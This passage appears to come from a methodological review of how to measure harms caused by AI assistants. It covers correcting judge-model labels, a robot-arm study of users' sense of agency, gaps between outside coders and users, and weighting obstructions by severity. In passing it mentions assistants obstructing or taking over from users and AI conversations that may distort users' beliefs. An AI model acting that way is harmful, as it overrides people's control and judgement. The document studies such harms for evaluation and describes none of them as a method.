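*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions. In a study of assistance, the judge model labels $N$ episodes and people code a separate random sample of $n$, which the judge also labels. Let $f$ be the judge's label (1 or 0) and $Y$ the human label. The estimated rate is:

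$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i}_{\text{judge's rate}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (f_j - Y_j)}_{\text{judge's average error}}$$

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the second term the *rectifier*. An approximate 95% interval is:

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

The two variances measure how much the judge's errors and labels vary across episodes. When $N$ is large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the errors, so an accurate judge produces a narrow interval.

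In an invented example, the model judge marks obstruction in 12% of 5,000 episodes. In another 300 episodes, human coders find obstruction in 28. The judge marks 22 of those, misses 6, and wrongly marks 14 clean episodes. Its rate is therefore too high by (14 − 6)/300 = 2.7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% − 2.7% = 9.3%, with an interval of ±3.0 points. The 300 human labels alone would also give 9.3%, with an interval of ±3.3 points. Adding the 5,000 model labels narrows the interval only about as much as human-coding another 50 episodes would.

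With a less accurate judge, the interval can be wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much weight, λ, to give the judge:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n\right)$$

The bars denote averages over the human-coded episodes or, for $\bar{f}_N$, over the 5,000 others. Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the original method. In the example, the best λ is about 0.56, which narrows the interval to ±2.5 points, so the model labels provide about as much information as 200 human-coded episodes. This saves a meaningful amount of coding, but people still have to code several hundred episodes for each assistant. If B's true rate were 5.3% and the judge had the same error rates, 300 human-coded episodes per assistant would give an interval of about ±3.3 points around the 4-point difference. The interval would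 be wider if several episodes came from each person.

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how the judge works, but in its basic form the human-coded episodes must be a random sample of the episodes being studied. A sample with extra flagged episodes needs the weights described earlier. Researchers also must not have used the human-coded episodes to tune the judge's prompt. Lee and colleagues point out that Rogan and Gladen's correction still works when the human-coded sample has a different share of obstructions, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. When researchers can choose at random which episodes people code, prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice for comparing assistants, because the main risk is that the judge's error rates differ between them. Neither method corrects mistakes in the human labels.

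### Better performance with a weaker sense of control

Accurate counts of takeover or obstruction do not show whether those events hurt anybody. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) studied a harm that a performance measure misses, a reduced sense of agency. Sense of agency is a person's experience of controlling events through their own actions. Twenty-four people steered a robot arm with a joystick to grasp a small can. The robot's control over the arm's direction varied from none to full, and participants were not told how much it had. The arm moved only while they used the joystick, but under full robot control it headed straight for the can whichever way they pushed.

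After each of five trials, participants rated four statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." When the robot had more control, the arm's path tended to be shorter and people felt less in control. Better performance, measured by a shorter path, therefore went with a weaker sense of agency, with a correlation of 0.52 between path length and sense of agency over 120 trials. The evidence is weaker than the small p-value suggests, because the test treats five trials from the same person as independent. The correlation also pools all levels of assistance, so it does not show that a shorter path would weaken the sense of agency at a fixed level. In some trials where the robot had a large share of the control, the path was close to the shortest possible and the rating was still above neutral.

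A coder watching these trials would mostly see an arm moving smoothly to the right object, and so would have no obstruction or misread goal to record. Opposing time would also miss much of the conflict, because it counts only commands more than 90 degrees apart. Collier and colleagues instead measured the angle between the person's command and the arm's actual movement. Trials with large average angles mostly had agency ratings below neutral. A program could use this angle to flag episodes for coders.

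People do not always mind a weaker sense of control. In a second part of the study, participants used a dial to set the robot's share of control. They kept it near the maximum in 20% of 192 trials and turned the help off in 5%. In just over half of the trials, the dial stayed near the middle, where it started, so many people may have left it alone. The participants came from a broad population, and Collier and colleagues caution that disabled people may experience agency differently. In an earlier three-week study they cite, people with spinal cord injuries needed much less effort with full autonomy but were more satisfied on average when they steered the robot themselves.

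### Coders and the people they watch

Asking the person affected is the obvious way to find out whether a coded event did harm. Further studies confirm that outsiders guess the answer poorly. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports a test in which annotators chose which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, and their agreement (κ) was only 0.19. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service chats, also found low agreement (α = 0.21) between outsiders' emotion labels and the participants' own. Müller and colleagues studied outsiders' ratings of how much control a user had over a recommendation system. The reliability of a single rating was 0.22, where 1 is perfect, and combining several ratings raised it to 0.59.

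Some dissatisfaction barely shows in the text. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could pick out messages that users sent after a ChatGPT answer that dissatisfied them. The users had marked these answers themselves, and about 18% of the 824 messages followed one. The best model scored 33% on precision averaged over different levels of recall, while guessing would score about 18%. One dissatisfied user, after getting a description for a shop's Instagram page, wrote only "SHORTER", a message that could equally be a routine request. The models saw at most two messages at a time, so a coder who reads the whole conversation may do better.

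A user's own report can miss harm that a coder would find. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed Claude value-laden judgements or decisions. Some users, for example, had Claude write their romantic messages word for word. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Thumbs-up ratings were less common than average when the user had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret, such as saying "it wasn't me".

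These ratings show that users can approve of an interaction and later regret it. They do not prove that users were wrong about their own interests, since a model assigned the harm labels and some people may want to defer. The code for agent takeover excludes anything the person asked for, so it misses the harm to a user who requests a message, sends it and regrets it.

People are not perfectly consistent either. In *AttuneBench* (2026), one participant rated their own conversation again some weeks later. They repeated their answers about how clear they had been but changed every answer about how well the replies fitted. This is a single case, so it shows only that such changes happen.

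Ratings also depend on which agents a person can compare. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, had 130 people play Overcooked and found that they preferred an agent called COLE to its rivals. Biswas and colleagues later found that four agents, including COLE, left most of people's handovers unused in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. COLE left the smallest share unused, at 70%. Players could reasonably prefer COLE even though it ignored most of their attempts to cooperate, and their preference would not reveal the problem that the agents shared.

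Missed handovers did not necessarily harm anyone, because either cook could make soup alone in that kitchen. Researchers could find out by showing players clips of missed handovers, mixed with clips in which coders had marked nothing, and asking whether anything in each clip had bothered them. The same test would suit the other codes:

| | The person objects to the clip | The person does not object |
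|---|---|---|
| Coders marked an event | Good evidence that the event did harm | The event was welcome, trivial or unnoticed |
| Coders marked nothing | The codebook may lack a code, or the harm left no visible trace | No sign of harm |

If people object to 60% of the takeovers and 10% of the unmarked clips, the code clearly captures something that matters to them, although it also includes many events they did not mind. An overall rating, such as players' helpfulness rating of AssistanceZero, cannot be used to check this.

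### Adding up events of different severity

An obstruction can be a wall that blocks a player for two seconds or a deleted database, so many researchers also code severity. Sharma and colleagues used four levels from "none" to "severe", and more than 95% of the judge model's labels were within one level of the human label. This is an easy test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

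Researchers turn levels into a score by giving each level a weight. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) describes a well-known scheme of this kind for machine translation. The researchers fixed the weight of a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error, and looked at how stable the ranking of translation systems was. They settled on 5, and left out a "critical" level because they expected annotators to disagree about where it began. A stable ranking does not show that a major error is five times as bad as a minor one.

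The weight given to severe obstructions can determine which assistant scores better. Suppose assistant A causes 10 minor obstructions and 1 severe one per 100 sessions, and B causes 2 minor and 3 severe. If a minor obstruction counts as 1 and a severe one as $w$, A scores $10 + w$ and B scores $2 + 3w$, where lower is better. The scores are equal at $w = 4$, and B scores better below that weight and A above it.

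A serious objection is that choosing $w$ means deciding how many small annoyances equal a large one. That is part of the person's reward, and researchers code episodes because nobody can write that reward down. *Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which ranks research opportunities on several criteria, describes such weights as "normative rather than learned". Leaving the weights out does not avoid the problem, because a plain total gives every event a weight of 1. Likewise, the agent benchmark *FinTrace* (2026) averages nine measures equally, so the six scored by a judge model carry two thirds of the weight.

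If developers train an agent on the score, the assumed reward can also become a real one. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added 0.3 times the number of useful handovers to an agent's training reward. Handovers increased and the agents' game scores stayed about the same. But the researchers chose the factor of 0.3, and a player who would rather cook alone might not want the extra handovers.

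Researchers can compare assistants without combining the codes into a total score. They can report a separate rate, with an interval, for each code and level of severity, alongside a measure of what the assistant accomplished. If one assistant is at least as good on every measure and better on some, it is better under any sensible weighting. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025), which discusses recommendation systems that serve several groups, also describes turning some measures into constraints. For example, a hospital might reject any robot with more than one severe obstruction per 1,000 sessions, then compare the rest on speed. Setting the limit is still a value judgement, but the hospital makes it openly and for its own patients.

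When each assistant is better on one rate, as with A and B, separate rates do not show which is better overall. Researchers can then test how much the choice of weights affects the result. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) drew 5,000 random sets of weights for eight measures and checked how often the same medical image classifiers ranked first. Applied to the obstruction example, this method would favour B in 80% of random weightings. But half of all the random weightings treat a minor obstruction as worse than a severe one. Excluding them reduces B's share to 60%, so even this test depends on which weightings the researcher considers reasonable.

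Choosing between A and B therefore requires a judgement about severity, which the coded episodes can't provide. The people who will use the assistant are better placed than the researcher to make that judgement. Using the same table of rates, one person building a house for fun may accept many small interruptions to avoid one collapsed roof, while another may find the constant interruptions worse.
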